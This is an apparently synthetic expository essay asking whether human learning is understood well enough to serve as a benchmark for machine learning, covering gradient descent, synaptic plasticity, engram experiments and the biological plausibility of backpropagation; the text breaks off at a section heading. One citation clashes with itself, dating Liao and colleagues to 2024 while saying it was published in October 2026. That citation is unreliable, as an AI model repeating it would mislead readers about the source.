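# Is human learning understood well enough to be a benchmark for machine learning?

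## What would it mean to measure machine learning against human learning?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that acquire abilities from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People have long compared these programs with human learners, and they usually judge the programs by the comparison. Some critics say that machines need too much data, since a child picks up a word after hearing it a few times. Others say that machines do not really learn, since nothing in them works like a brain. Both complaints assume that somebody knows how much experience a child needs and how a brain learns. It is not obvious that anybody does, and this matters more for some comparisons than for others.

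Learning, broadly, is change through experience that improves later performance. A girl who grows ten centimetres in a year may get better at basketball without having learned anything, because growth is not experience. A driver who brakes for a dog has responded to experience, but has learned only if she later drives differently. Rothschild (2026) uses a looser definition in *The New Associationism*, a philosophical paper on what AI suggests about human learning. He counts "any computational process that uses input data to improve performance", and accepts that a word processor then learns when its user picks a new font. The meaning of the word also depends on the scale at which people study learning. *Dynamic rewiring of electrophysiological brain networks during learning* (2023) describes learning in behaviour as a slow and demanding activity becoming automatic, and in the brain as a change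 in the connections between cells.

### Brains and artificial networks

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons. When the combined effect of those signals is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre towards the next cells. One neuron does very little by itself. A brain's abilities depend on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly.

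A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, an arriving pulse releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of that influence varies between synapses and can change with activity. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr estimated that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as neurons, whereas the computers of his day had roughly as many connections as switching elements.

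An artificial neural network is loosely modelled on this arrangement. It is software made of simple units that pass numbers to one another, usually through many layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training the network means adjusting its weights. The engineer chooses a measure of error, called the loss, which compares the network's output with the right answer. The training program then reduces the loss by a method called gradient descent. It works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For example, suppose a network has a single weight *w* and outputs *w* times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error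 with respect to *w* is −16, so raising *w* reduces the error. A step of one tenth the size of the slope takes *w* to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the squared error down to 0.64. A second step, again one tenth of the new slope, brings the output to 5.84. Large networks do the same with billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates all the slopes.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start with pretraining, in which developers train a network on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Reinforcement learning gives the system less information to learn from. The system tries actions and receives a reward, a score for how well it did, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In chess, the reward may be a single win or loss after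 dozens of moves, with no indication of which moves were responsible. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning after pretraining, for example by rewarding a language model for correctly solving a mathematics problem.

Developers normally leave a language model's weights unchanged after release. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, write that changing them requires training infrastructure, risks wiping out old abilities, and means repeating evaluation and safety checks each time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for a released model to keep updating itself, treats the checks as the greatest burden, because test reports, safety reviews and sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights.

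A released model can still learn in context, which means picking up a pattern from examples in its current input without any change to its weights. Given five invented nouns with their invented plurals, it may correctly form the plural of a sixth, but it will not retain the plurals in a new conversation. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism of in-context learning as still largely a mystery, but offers a partial account. It shows that, for a standard building block of these models, processing an input together with the examples is mathematically equivalent to processing the input alone with slightly altered weights.

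A model can also learn without changing its weights. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes memory software, let a model keep written notes while it attempted 97 simulated bank-customer tasks four times each. After every failure, the model saw the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 39.7% of attempts with notes and 24.8% without them. Some of that gain must come from looking up answers to tasks the model had already seen, but it is still a change through experience that improves later performance. So anyone comparing machine and human learning has to specify which process they mean. An adult who learns a card game in an evening seems very fast compared with pretraining, but perhaps not compared with a pretrained model that has just read the rules.

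### Four uses of the comparison

A traveller who wonders whether a translation app is as good as her bilingual friend is using a performance standard, which requires the machine to do a task as well as people do. To apply it properly, she needs a human baseline, the measured performance of a group of people on the same test the machine takes. One friend is a poor baseline. She needs to know whether the people tested are tourists or professional translators, how long they get, and whether they may use a dictionary, but not how they learned French.

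Under an efficiency standard, a machine should need only as much experience, time or energy to learn something as people do. A common example is the child who sees one picture of a giraffe and knows what a giraffe is from then on. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, quotes a 2016 machine-learning paper that makes this claim, and objects to how it counts what the child needed. By the time the child opens the book, she has had a continuous stream of sight, sound and touch, and adults have pointed at things and named them for her. Evolution has also shaped her nervous system over millions of years. An efficiency standard therefore requires some measure of what contributed to the human's learning. That is much harder to get than a test score, but it is still a measurement of people, which in principle requires no theory of the brain.

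A mechanism standard judges whether a machine learns, or learns properly, by whether it learns by the same process as a brain. People apply this standard when they object that a machine only predicts the next word and that children don't learn to talk like that. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, applied it on a podcast in 2025. Rothschild quotes him as saying that supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples paired with correct answers, does not happen in nature, and that squirrels do not go to school. Rothschild agrees that nature provides no ready-made answers, but suspects that brains may construct their own, for instance by predicting what they are about to sense and checking the prediction. Test scores will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what happens inside brains. Applying a mechanism standard requires knowing how the brain learns,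 and Rothschild thinks that nobody yet has a well-developed theory of that.

Some engineers use the brain's way of learning as a template for building machines. Software that finds the cats in someone's photo collection may use a convolutional network, which processes every small patch of an image in the same way, a structure that Rothschild describes as modelled on the mammalian brain. Behrouz and colleagues built an experimental network that updates some of its parts often and others rarely, inspired by the different speeds of brain rhythms. This kind of copying also requires knowledge of mechanisms, and some idea of which features of a brain matter for learning and which are accidents of biology. Mistakes about the brain do less damage here, however. If neuroscientists abandoned the account of brain rhythms that inspired this network, its scores on language tests would still be valid,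 whereas a verdict that some machine fails to learn properly would lose its basis if it rested on the same account.

Arguments often shift from one use to another. For example, "It needs far more examples than we do, so it isn't learning the way we do" moves from efficiency to mechanism. This step is unsafe because two learners could follow the same process and still need very different amounts of data if one began with a stronger inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others before it has seen the data. Similarly, matching people on an exam doesn't show that a machine learned the material as they did.

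### Three levels of explanation

Knowing "how something works" can mean several things, which are usually separated using Marr's three levels. Marr held that understanding any information-processing device requires all three, and he illustrated them with a cash register. The top level is the problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. A register adds, and Marr explains why it should. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these requirements. The middle level is the procedure, such as writing numbers in decimal digits and adding from the right, carrying when a column passes nine. The bottom level is the physical machinery, such as cogs or transistors. A child doing sums on paper may follow the same procedure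 as the register with entirely different machinery.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a person can be right about one and wrong about another. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio, for example, devised a procedure for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception then convinced them that the brain did not use it, so they replaced the procedure but kept their account of the problem. When critics objected that brains work in parallel and computers step by step, Marr replied that this was a difference of procedure and no reason to think a computer could not perform the same tasks. He also criticized those who looked only at the machinery, comparing the attempt to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

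Catching a ball shows how uneven knowledge can be across the levels. A baseball fielder's problem is easy to state. She has to reach the landing point no later than the ball does, and school physics describes the ball's flight tolerably well. The procedure she uses is less clear. Brown University (2010) described three theories that Fink, Foo and Warren set out to test. In the first, the fielder unconsciously calculates the trajectory and runs to the predicted landing point. In the second, she runs so that the ball's image seems to trace a straight line. In the third, called optical acceleration cancellation, she attends to the angle at which she is looking up and runs so that the image climbs at a steady rate.

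Algebra shows why the steady-rate rule works. Without air resistance, the ball approaches the fielder at a constant horizontal speed *u*. If it will return to eye level where she stands, *T* seconds after leaving the bat, then at time *t* its height above her eyes is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from her is *u*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of her viewing angle is the height divided by the distance. The *T* − *t* terms cancel, leaving *gt*/(2*u*), which grows at a constant rate. The ball will go over her head if the growth speeds up and drop short if it slows down, so she can use the rule without knowing *g*, *u* or where the ball will land.

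Researchers disagree about whether people actually catch this way. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (2013) ruled out the idea that fielders calculate where the ball will land, arguing that they would then run straight to that point, which real fielders usually do not do. But in *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) pointed out that under normal gravity, a fielder who keeps revising a prediction takes almost the same path as one who follows the steady-rate rule. To separate the two, they had people run after balls in virtual reality under simulated gravity equal to the Earth's, or 10% weaker or stronger. The paths of the 11 people whose data they analysed shifted with gravity much as the predictive model implied, and the steady-rate rule could not reproduce the pattern even with extra adjustable parameters.

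This evidence is clever but thin. The balls met no air resistance, and participants didn't catch them. Each ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had arrived. *The earlier you know, the smoother you act*, a 2026 study of juggling, still cites research supporting both accounts.

All of that concerns how practised people intercept things. Researchers know much less about how people learn to do so, as Zhao, Straub and Rothkopf (2023) remark in *People learn a two-stage control for faster locomotor interception*. They had eight people steer a virtual car into a moving target over five practice sessions, with feedback on how long each interception took. The drivers learned to start with a sharp turn and then hold the target at a nearly steady angle from their heading. The study describes well how their steering changed but leaves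 open what process changed it.

The physical evidence is even coarser. Driemeyer, Boyke and colleagues (2008), in *Changes in Gray Matter Induced by Learning*, scanned 20 adults who were learning to juggle. They confirmed an earlier finding that grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies, increases in a visual area sensitive to motion. Such scans show roughly where tissue changed, but not which synapses changed or how the change helps someone catch a ball. There is also a lot to find, since Kogan, Lu and Zuo (2023), in *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning*, describe learning a new motor skill as involving complex changes within many brain regions and in the long-range connections between them.

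A researcher studying catching could set a fair performance standard by counting catches, and a rough efficiency standard by counting practice throws and asking about the learners' earlier experience with balls. To claim that a robot learns to catch as people do, or to build the human method into a robot, she would need facts that researchers still dispute or have not found. Other kinds of learning may be better or worse understood. Whether human learning can serve each of the four uses depends on whether the knowledge that use requires exists.

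## How does experience change the brain?

Decades of experiments support the view that experience changes the strength of synapses. Neuroscientists call lasting change of this kind synaptic plasticity. Most also accept that the changed synapses store what the animal has learned, but this view faces serious objections, and nobody can yet say how a set of synapses holds one particular memory.

### How synapses get stronger

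In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020) explain in *Memory engrams* that Hebb thought an experience would bind the neurons it activated into a group, which he called a cell assembly. When a barking dog bites a child, for example, neurons that respond to the bark and neurons that respond to the pain are active at once. If the connections between them grow stronger, a bark alone may later activate the whole group and frighten the child. The group could lose a few cells without losing the memory, though the memory would be less complete.

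Hebb described a change that nobody had yet observed. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported one like it. They sent a rapid burst of electrical pulses along a pathway in the brain, and afterwards a single test pulse produced a larger response in the receiving cells. Neuroscientists call this effect long-term potentiation, or LTP. Slow stimulation weakens synapses instead. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) reports that LTP usually fades within hours in tissue kept alive in a dish, but *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) cites evidence that LTP can last at least a year.

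The best-studied form of LTP depends on a protein called the NMDA receptor. At the synapses involved, the sending cell releases a chemical messenger, glutamate, which binds to receptors on the receiving cell. Some of these, the AMPA receptors, then let in charged particles that push the cell towards firing. The NMDA receptor also contains a channel, but a magnesium ion plugs it while the receiving cell is quiet, so glutamate alone has little effect on this receptor. The plug comes out only when the cell's voltage has risen, usually because many of its synapses are active together. The channel therefore opens only if the sending cell has just released glutamate and the receiving cell is already active, which is why Abraham and colleagues call the receptor a coincidence detector. Calcium then flows in and starts chemical reactions that lead the cell to add AMPA receptors at that synapse, so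 the same amount of glutamate has a larger effect the next time it arrives.

This makes LTP a plausible basis for memory. Only synapses that have received glutamate change, so a cell can strengthen one input without strengthening them all. A weak input that could not open the channel alone can open it when strong inputs are active at the same time, as linking the bark to the bite requires. Calcium can also weaken a synapse, depending on how much enters and in what pattern.

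Experiments on spike-timing-dependent plasticity have measured how close together two cells must fire for the synapse between them to change. The synapse usually strengthens if a pulse reaches it just before the receiving cell fires, and usually weakens if the pulse arrives just after, too late to have helped cause the firing. Gershman puts the limit at about 40 to 60 milliseconds, beyond which the synapse doesn't change. Even within that limit, the outcome varies widely with the procedure and the brain region.

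Animals learn across much longer gaps. A rat that drinks sweetened water and falls ill 12 hours later will avoid the drink afterwards, even if this has happened only once. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a process that can link events seconds apart, called behavioural-timescale plasticity, in the hippocampus, a region important for remembering places and events. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Occasionally a neuron's outer dendrites, the branches on which it receives inputs, produce a plateau, a rise in voltage and calcium that lasts much longer than an ordinary pulse. In this process, one plateau is enough to strengthen inputs that were active within seconds of it, before or after. If a plateau occurs as a mouse passes a water spout, inputs that were active on the approach grow stronger, so on the next lap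 the neuron may start firing before the mouse gets there. This helps explain how an animal could learn from a single event, but not how the rat learns across 12 hours.

### Two rules in one neuron

Much of this knowledge comes from experiments that used electrical stimulation in place of learning. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama investigated which synapses change when an animal learns something. *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiment. Over two weeks, mice learned to press a lever for water when they heard a tone. The researchers had equipped neurons in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, with two kinds of sensor. One detected glutamate arriving at a single synapse, and the other detected calcium in the receiving neuron, which showed when that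 neuron was active. With a powerful microscope, the team could watch individual synapses while the mice practised.

The neurons they chose have apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the brain, and basal dendrites, which branch out close to the cell body. On the basal dendrites, a synapse tended to strengthen if it had been active when the neuron fired, much as Hebb proposed. On the apical dendrites, a synapse tended to strengthen if it had been active at the same time as its neighbours on the branch.

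Those results were correlations, so the researchers also stopped some of the neurons from firing. According to the abstract in the Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025), this reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but did not affect the apical dendrites. If all of a neuron's synapses followed Hebb's rule, silencing the neuron should have reduced strengthening everywhere, because the rule requires the neuron to fire. A description of learning in these cells therefore needs at least two rules, and a synapse's position determines which one applies. One underlying mechanism might still produce both. For instance, every synapse might respond to the local voltage. Near the cell body, that voltage could depend mainly on the neuron's own firing, while farther out it could depend mainly on neighbouring synapses.

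An earlier experiment on a different kind of learning also found a difference between dendrites. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022, *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*) taught mice to fear a sound and recorded from neurons in the auditory cortex. After training, the sound produced larger responses in the outermost dendrites but not in the basal ones.

Wright and his colleagues studied one type of neuron in one region of the mouse brain, and other neurons may follow other rules. In *Your brain doesn't learn the way we thought*, Wright and Komiyama (2025) say they do not know exactly why or how the two groups of synapses differ. Still, the finding weakens the objection that machines do not follow the brain's learning rule, because the brain seems to have several. Artificial networks usually apply one rule throughout, as UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers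 How Our Brain Learns* points out, but nobody yet knows what they would gain from a second rule.

### Finding the cells behind a memory

The physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain is called an engram, a word the zoologist Richard Semon introduced in 1904. Researchers look for engrams using genes that switch on in a neuron soon after it has been active. They alter an animal's neurons to produce a lasting label when these genes switch on, and use a drug to limit the labelling to a chosen period. Every neuron that was active while the animal learned something then carries the label.

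Josselyn and Tonegawa, who each led some of the main experiments, review the results. In one early study, mice learned to expect a shock after a tone, and the researchers labelled neurons that were active during the learning in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. When they put the mice back in the box three days later, more of the labelled neurons became active again than chance would predict.

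Josselyn's team removed part of an engram. They used a virus to make a small random set of amygdala neurons more excitable, which made those neurons more likely to become part of the memory. After training, they killed these cells, and the mice no longer froze in fear at the tone. The mice could still learn a new fear, so the amygdala still worked. Killing a similar number of other neurons left the memory intact.

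Tonegawa's team did the reverse. They labelled hippocampal neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a box, using a label that made the cells respond to light. Then they put the mice in a different box, where nothing bad had happened to them. The mice behaved normally until light from an optical fibre switched on the labelled cells, and then they froze. The light had no such effect in mice whose learning the team had blocked, so it was not simply triggering a reflex.

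Together, these experiments show that recalling a memory can depend on particular cells and that activating such cells can be enough to produce the learned behaviour, but they don't show where the information is stored. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, an essay gathering the views of eight scientists, points out that the light activates whole cells, not selected synapses. The labelled cells might trigger recall in other cells that hold the memory.

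Other experiments have targeted synapses more directly. In one that Abraham and colleagues describe, researchers gave animals shocks while using light to stimulate a pathway that normally carries sound to the amygdala. The animals came to fear the stimulation. A pattern of light that weakened the pathway's synapses abolished the fear, and a pattern that strengthened them restored it. Most of these synapses sit on spines, which are tiny bumps on dendrites. Another team used light to shrink the spines that had grown during motor learning, and the animals lost the skill.

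Gershman accepts that such results show that synapses matter to memory, but asks whether they store it or are only needed to express it. Cutting the wire to a loudspeaker silences a recording without erasing it. An experiment with labelled cells suggests that a brain can likewise keep a memory that it seems to have lost. Just after mice had learned to fear a box, researchers gave them a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The mice then seemed to have forgotten the fear, and one set of hippocampal synapses had lost the strength it gained during learning. But the mice still froze when researchers shone light on the labelled cells.

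Tonegawa concludes that the memory is stored in the pattern of connections between cells, and that the strength of those connections determines how easily the animal can retrieve it. Abraham and colleagues add that the drug may have spared unmeasured changes at other synapses.

Evidence on how learning changes the connections between neurons is mixed. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* describes experiments where learning produced larger and more densely packed synapses between labelled cells in two linked parts of the hippocampus. But *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), which reconstructed the same pathway with electron microscopy, found that neurons active during learning had no strong preference for connecting with one another. Instead, they had gained more endings that each form several synapses, whether or not the receiving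 cells had also been active, which a simple version of Hebb's proposal would not predict.

### What neuroscientists believe

According to a 2016 review, there was "a clear consensus" that memories lie in specific assemblies of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) checked this in *What are memories made of?* by surveying neuroscientists. They emailed 273 people who had published on engrams or related topics, of whom 33 replied, and 3,830 people listed in the abstracts of a computational and systems neuroscience conference, of whom 279 replied. Of these 312 respondents, 70.5% agreed that the physical basis of long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details.

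Respondents agreed less on more specific questions. 45.6% thought that a complete static map of a brain, down to its molecules, would in principle allow someone to read out a particular memory, such as the route through a maze, while 32.1% did not. Respondents also estimated the chance that a perfectly preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median describes neither group well. They also disagreed about which physical features, from single molecules up to parts of cells, someone would need to measure to read memories.

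These figures are a rough guide to opinion. Only 12.1% of the engram researchers responded, and only 7.3% of the conference group, which leans towards computation. The survey had no separate questions about memories for events and memories for skills, which may work differently. Some respondents who agreed with the main statement added comments such as "wild speculation". The statement also combined connectivity with synaptic strength, so people who share Tonegawa's view and people who think strength is what matters could both agree with it.

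### Objections to storage in synapses

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel thinks most researchers are looking for memories in the wrong place. *The physical basis of memory* (Gallistel, 2021) argues that memories consist of facts, many of them numerical, and that a strengthened connection is only an association. Someone who knows only that JA is associated with BP cannot tell whether they are towns, chemicals or a divorced couple. They can infer a great deal once they know that JA is BP's former wife.

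Gallistel's main example is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs straight home. To do this, it must keep a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. If its paces are one millimetre long, a trip of a kilometre means about a million updates, and each must leave a physical trace distinct from the one before. Gallistel thinks that synapses are too large and too slow to build for this, and that molecules inside the neuron, perhaps similar to RNA, would work much better. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, so each unit can hold two bits. A chain of 11 units can therefore take 2²², or about four million, different forms. He estimates that storing the ant's position in two such chains would take fewer than 100 molecules of ATP, which cells use for energy, whereas a single nerve pulse uses about 100 million.

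The energy comparison is weaker than it looks, because it compares the energy needed to store information with the energy needed to send it. A synapse can keep its strength without transmitting a pulse. Language models can answer many factual questions from their connection weights alone, which undermines the claim that connections cannot hold facts. This does not show that brains store facts the same way, but it removes one reason to think they cannot. Gallistel has also not identified the molecule or the machinery that would read it.

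Some experiments suggest that memories can be stored inside neurons. In one, researchers studied neurons in the cerebellum, a region involved in coordinating movement, and stimulated two of their inputs a fixed interval apart. The neurons learned the interval, and the data indicated that the memory was stored inside them rather than in the surrounding network. In another, researchers took RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks and injected it into slugs that had not. The second group then withdrew more strongly from a light touch, as shocked slugs do.

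Abraham and colleagues consider the sea slug result difficult, and perhaps impossible, to reconcile with storage in synapses, although they note that other laboratories could not reproduce the results behind similar claims in the 1960s. The RNA also made sensory neurons more excitable, so it may have transferred a general sensitivity, which is much simpler than the memory of a place or a face.

The main difficulty with the idea that memories are stored inside cells is that learning can strengthen some of a neuron's synapses and not others. A neuron may have thousands of synapses, and it is hard to see how molecules in its nucleus could specify which ones should change. Critics of the synaptic account also disagree among themselves. *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?* (2021) reports that David Glanzman, one of Abraham's co-authors, favours the cell nucleus, while Germund Hesslow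 places the mechanism inside the neuron and rejects Tonegawa's idea that the circuit stores the memory. Gershman offers a compromise in which molecules store the brain's model of how the world produces sensations, and synapses store a quick way to infer the causes of those sensations. This would give both kinds of change a purpose, but the theory still needs testing.

Another objection is that synapses do not last. Over three weeks, most spines in the auditory cortex grow or shrink by a factor of two or more, and in the hippocampus the average spine survives only one or two weeks. Some of this instability may come from the method, since researchers who look through a thinned skull see more stable spines than those who cut a window in it. Some spines do last for months, and mice retain a motor skill better when more of the spines that grew during training survive.

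A memory might also outlast the synapses that store it. If one neuron contacts another through two synapses with strengths of 3 and 1, and these change to 2 and 2, the combined effect is the same. The brain may also repair fading connections by reactivating old memories. Gershman thinks such ideas can explain how memories survive ordinary synaptic turnover, but finds more drastic cases harder to explain. Ground squirrels, for example, lose 50 to 65% of their synapses during hibernation and regain them within two hours of waking, and some evidence suggests they still remember things they learned beforehand.

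Patterns of activity change as well, even when the animal's surroundings do not. In long recordings of place cells, the cells that fire at a given spot are gradually replaced by others, a process called representational drift. Drift may simply result from synapse turnover, or it may help the brain update its memories. It does not contradict the engram results, because shining light on labelled cells can still produce recall weeks after training. The scientists The Transmitter consulted all accepted that drift is real, and most thought that synapses, cells and circuits store memories jointly. However, drift complicates any attempt to match memories to patterns of firing, because a match may not hold from one month to the next.

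### What is settled

Abraham and colleagues set out four tests for the claim that synaptic changes store memories. Learning should produce detectable changes, preventing those changes should prevent learning, and reversing them should erase the memory. Finally, making the same changes in an animal that never had the experience should give it the memory.

Many studies have passed the first test, so we can safely say that learning changes synapses. Results on the second test are mostly positive, with some exceptions. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors can stop rats from learning where a platform is hidden in a pool of water, but rats with some earlier training can learn it despite the drug. Certain genetically altered mice also learn this task normally despite weak LTP in the hippocampus. Memory therefore does not need every kind of synaptic change in every part of the brain. However, the experiments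 that weakened particular synapses in the amygdala and motor cortex are good evidence that some memories need some of these changes.

Very little evidence exists on the fourth test, which bears most directly on how synapses encode content. To write a chosen memory into a brain, a researcher would have to know which synapses to adjust and by how much. Scientists have implanted simple memories in mice, but only by stimulating cells and letting the brain make its own changes. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics, where biologists know that three units of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Neuroscientists have no agreed equivalent for memory. Anyone applying a mechanism standard to a machine can be confident that brains learn partly by changing connections, as artificial networks also do in their own way. Whether the two learn in the same way depends largely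 on the rules by which synapses change and the code by which they store content, and both remain open questions.

Nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from animals, mainly mice and rats. Researchers cannot label engrams in healthy volunteers, because doing so means altering the genes of living neurons and passing light into the brain. Some broader evidence does come from people. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient's long-term memories survive, so those memories cannot depend on continuous activity. But that does not show which synapses changed or by what rule. Even among mice, the way the brain stores a memory may vary with age. *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which young and old mice learned to fear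 a box equally well. In one part of the hippocampus, the young mice relied on LTP, while the old ones formed spines that received more than one input.

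## How does the brain work out which connections to change?

When a violinist plays a note flat, a vast number of synapses contribute to the mistake. To play it better next time, she needs some to strengthen and others to weaken, preferably without spoiling the notes she already plays well. Credit assignment means working out which connections should change, and in which direction, to improve a result.

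Hebb's rule does not do this, because it strengthens connections between cells that are active together whether or not the note was in tune. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits. When they used only a Hebbian rule, which does not favour changes that improve the final answer, units in the middle layer came to respond to something like the average picture of a digit. Some responded to several different digits, and the network classified the pictures poorly.

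### Backpropagation in a chain of two weights

Artificial networks use backpropagation to work out how to change each connection. A simple example is a network with one input, one middle unit and one output. The input is 1, the first weight *w*₁ is 0.5 and the second weight *w*₂ is 2, so the middle unit's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. The target is 2, so the error, output minus target, is −1. The loss, defined as half the squared error, is 0.5.

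A small increase in *w*₂ raises the output by that increase times the middle unit's activity, so the slope of the loss with respect to *w*₂ is the error times the activity, −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. A small increase in *w*₁ raises the middle unit's activity, and *w*₂ doubles the effect on the output. The slope for *w*₁ is the error times *w*₂ times the input, −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. Raising either weight reduces the loss, and *w*₁ has four times the effect. Increasing each weight by one tenth of the size of its slope takes *w*₁ to 0.7 and *w*₂ to 2.05. The output rises to 1.435 and the loss falls to 0.16.

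In a larger network, the algorithm starts at the output and works back one layer at a time:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(aₗ)

Here δₗ is the list of error signals for the units in layer *l*, and Wₗ₊₁ is the table of weights from that layer to the next. The raised T means the algorithm uses those weights in the reverse direction. The last term is how strongly each unit's output responds to a small change in its input, and ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit. The slope for any weight is the error signal at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight, whereas testing a billion weights one by one would take a billion trials.

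### Why brains probably don't do exactly this

The correction to *w*₁ depends on *w*₂. A computer reads *w*₂ from memory. In a brain, *w*₁ would be the strength of a synapse onto the middle neuron, and *w*₂ the strength of a different synapse, at the far end of that neuron's fibre. Synapses generally carry signals in one direction, so the error can't return by the same route. A separate backward pathway could carry it, but that pathway would have to multiply the error by *w*₂, which is 2 at first and 2.05 after the first step. This is called the weight transport problem, and Francis Crick had raised it by 1989.

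*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning methods, lists several more objections. Backpropagation uses the slope of each neuron's output, the σ′ term, but a real neuron either fires or doesn't, and the slope of an all-or-nothing pulse is either zero or undefined. Backpropagation also alternates between two phases. Activity flows forward, then errors flow back, and no weight can change until the errors arrive. Real neurons send and receive signals in both directions continuously. A violinist, for example, still hears the music while she learns from the last bar.

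Errors can also be negative, like the −1 in the chain, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. The brain would need some other way to signal "too low", such as a dip below a cell's normal rate. Weights in artificial networks can also go from positive to negative during training, but Galloni and colleagues point out that an excitatory synapse cannot become an inhibitory one.

Storage is another problem. The correction to *w*₂ used the middle unit's activity of 0.5, which the computer had kept from the forward phase. For a sequence such as speech or movement, the standard method stores every unit's activity at every moment, then works backwards through the whole sequence. It is hard to see how neurons could keep such a complete record.

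These objections all apply to backpropagation as computers run it. A brain might still make similar corrections by another method, and theorists have proposed several.

### Sending the error back through other connections

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published a simple answer to weight transport, called feedback alignment. They sent the error back through fixed random weights unrelated to the forward ones. In the chain, this means replacing *w*₂ with a fixed random number when correcting *w*₁, and changing nothing else. If the number is 1, the slope for *w*₁ becomes −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 instead of −2. The same step of one tenth takes *w*₁ to 0.6 and the output to 1.23, which is slower progress but still in the right direction.

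If the random number is −1, *w*₁ initially moves the wrong way. The output drops from 1 to 0.82 after one step and to about −1.9 after eight. By then *w*₁ is negative, so the middle unit's activity is also negative, and the ordinary correction lowers *w*₂. Eventually *w*₂ becomes negative too, which gives it the same sign as the random number. The two negative weights multiply to give a positive output, which reaches 1.98 after 15 steps. This is called "alignment" because the forward weight has adapted to the feedback.

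A real synapse could not have switched from positive to negative like that. One variant therefore gives each backward connection the same sign as its forward counterpart but not the same strength. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, considers this more biologically plausible than an exact match, because the two pathways need to agree only on whether a connection excites or inhibits.

Backward connections can also learn to match the forward ones. Suppose a forward weight is 2 and its backward counterpart is 1. In the Kolen–Pollack method, both weights receive the same corrections and decay a little at each step. If they lose a tenth of their strength each time, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, and eventually disappears. Neither weight's update depends on the other's value, because the correction is the product of the sender's activity and the receiver's error, and both signals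 can be present at both connections. In a newer proposal, described in the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), random fluctuations in the activity of artificial neurons can reveal where forward and backward connections differ, so that distant synapses align without communicating directly.

Many of these methods assume that each forward neuron already has a partner in the backward pathway. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024), in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, published in *PNAS* in October 2026, object that this assumes the circuit that needs explaining. As Liao told Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, the brain has no external designer and "has to organize itself". Their simulated network begins with one stream of neurons carrying sensory information up and another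 carrying errors down. Random connections between the streams guide changes in synapses but do not make cells fire. Under local learning rules, these connections organize themselves, and the weight changes come to approximate gradient descent. In some image tests the network matched backpropagation, and it did best when it had about five to eight times as many feedback connections as forward ones.

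The cortex, the brain's outer layer, also has dense feedback connections, but this resemblance doesn't prove that it learns the way the model does. In the commentary *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Huh (2026) points out that small mismatches between the streams compound from layer to layer, so versions with more layers can fail to learn. The model also still alternates between a forward and a backward phase. Nobody has directly shown that the cortex contains connections that deliver teaching signals without also affecting ordinary firing.

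### Letting activity settle before the weights change

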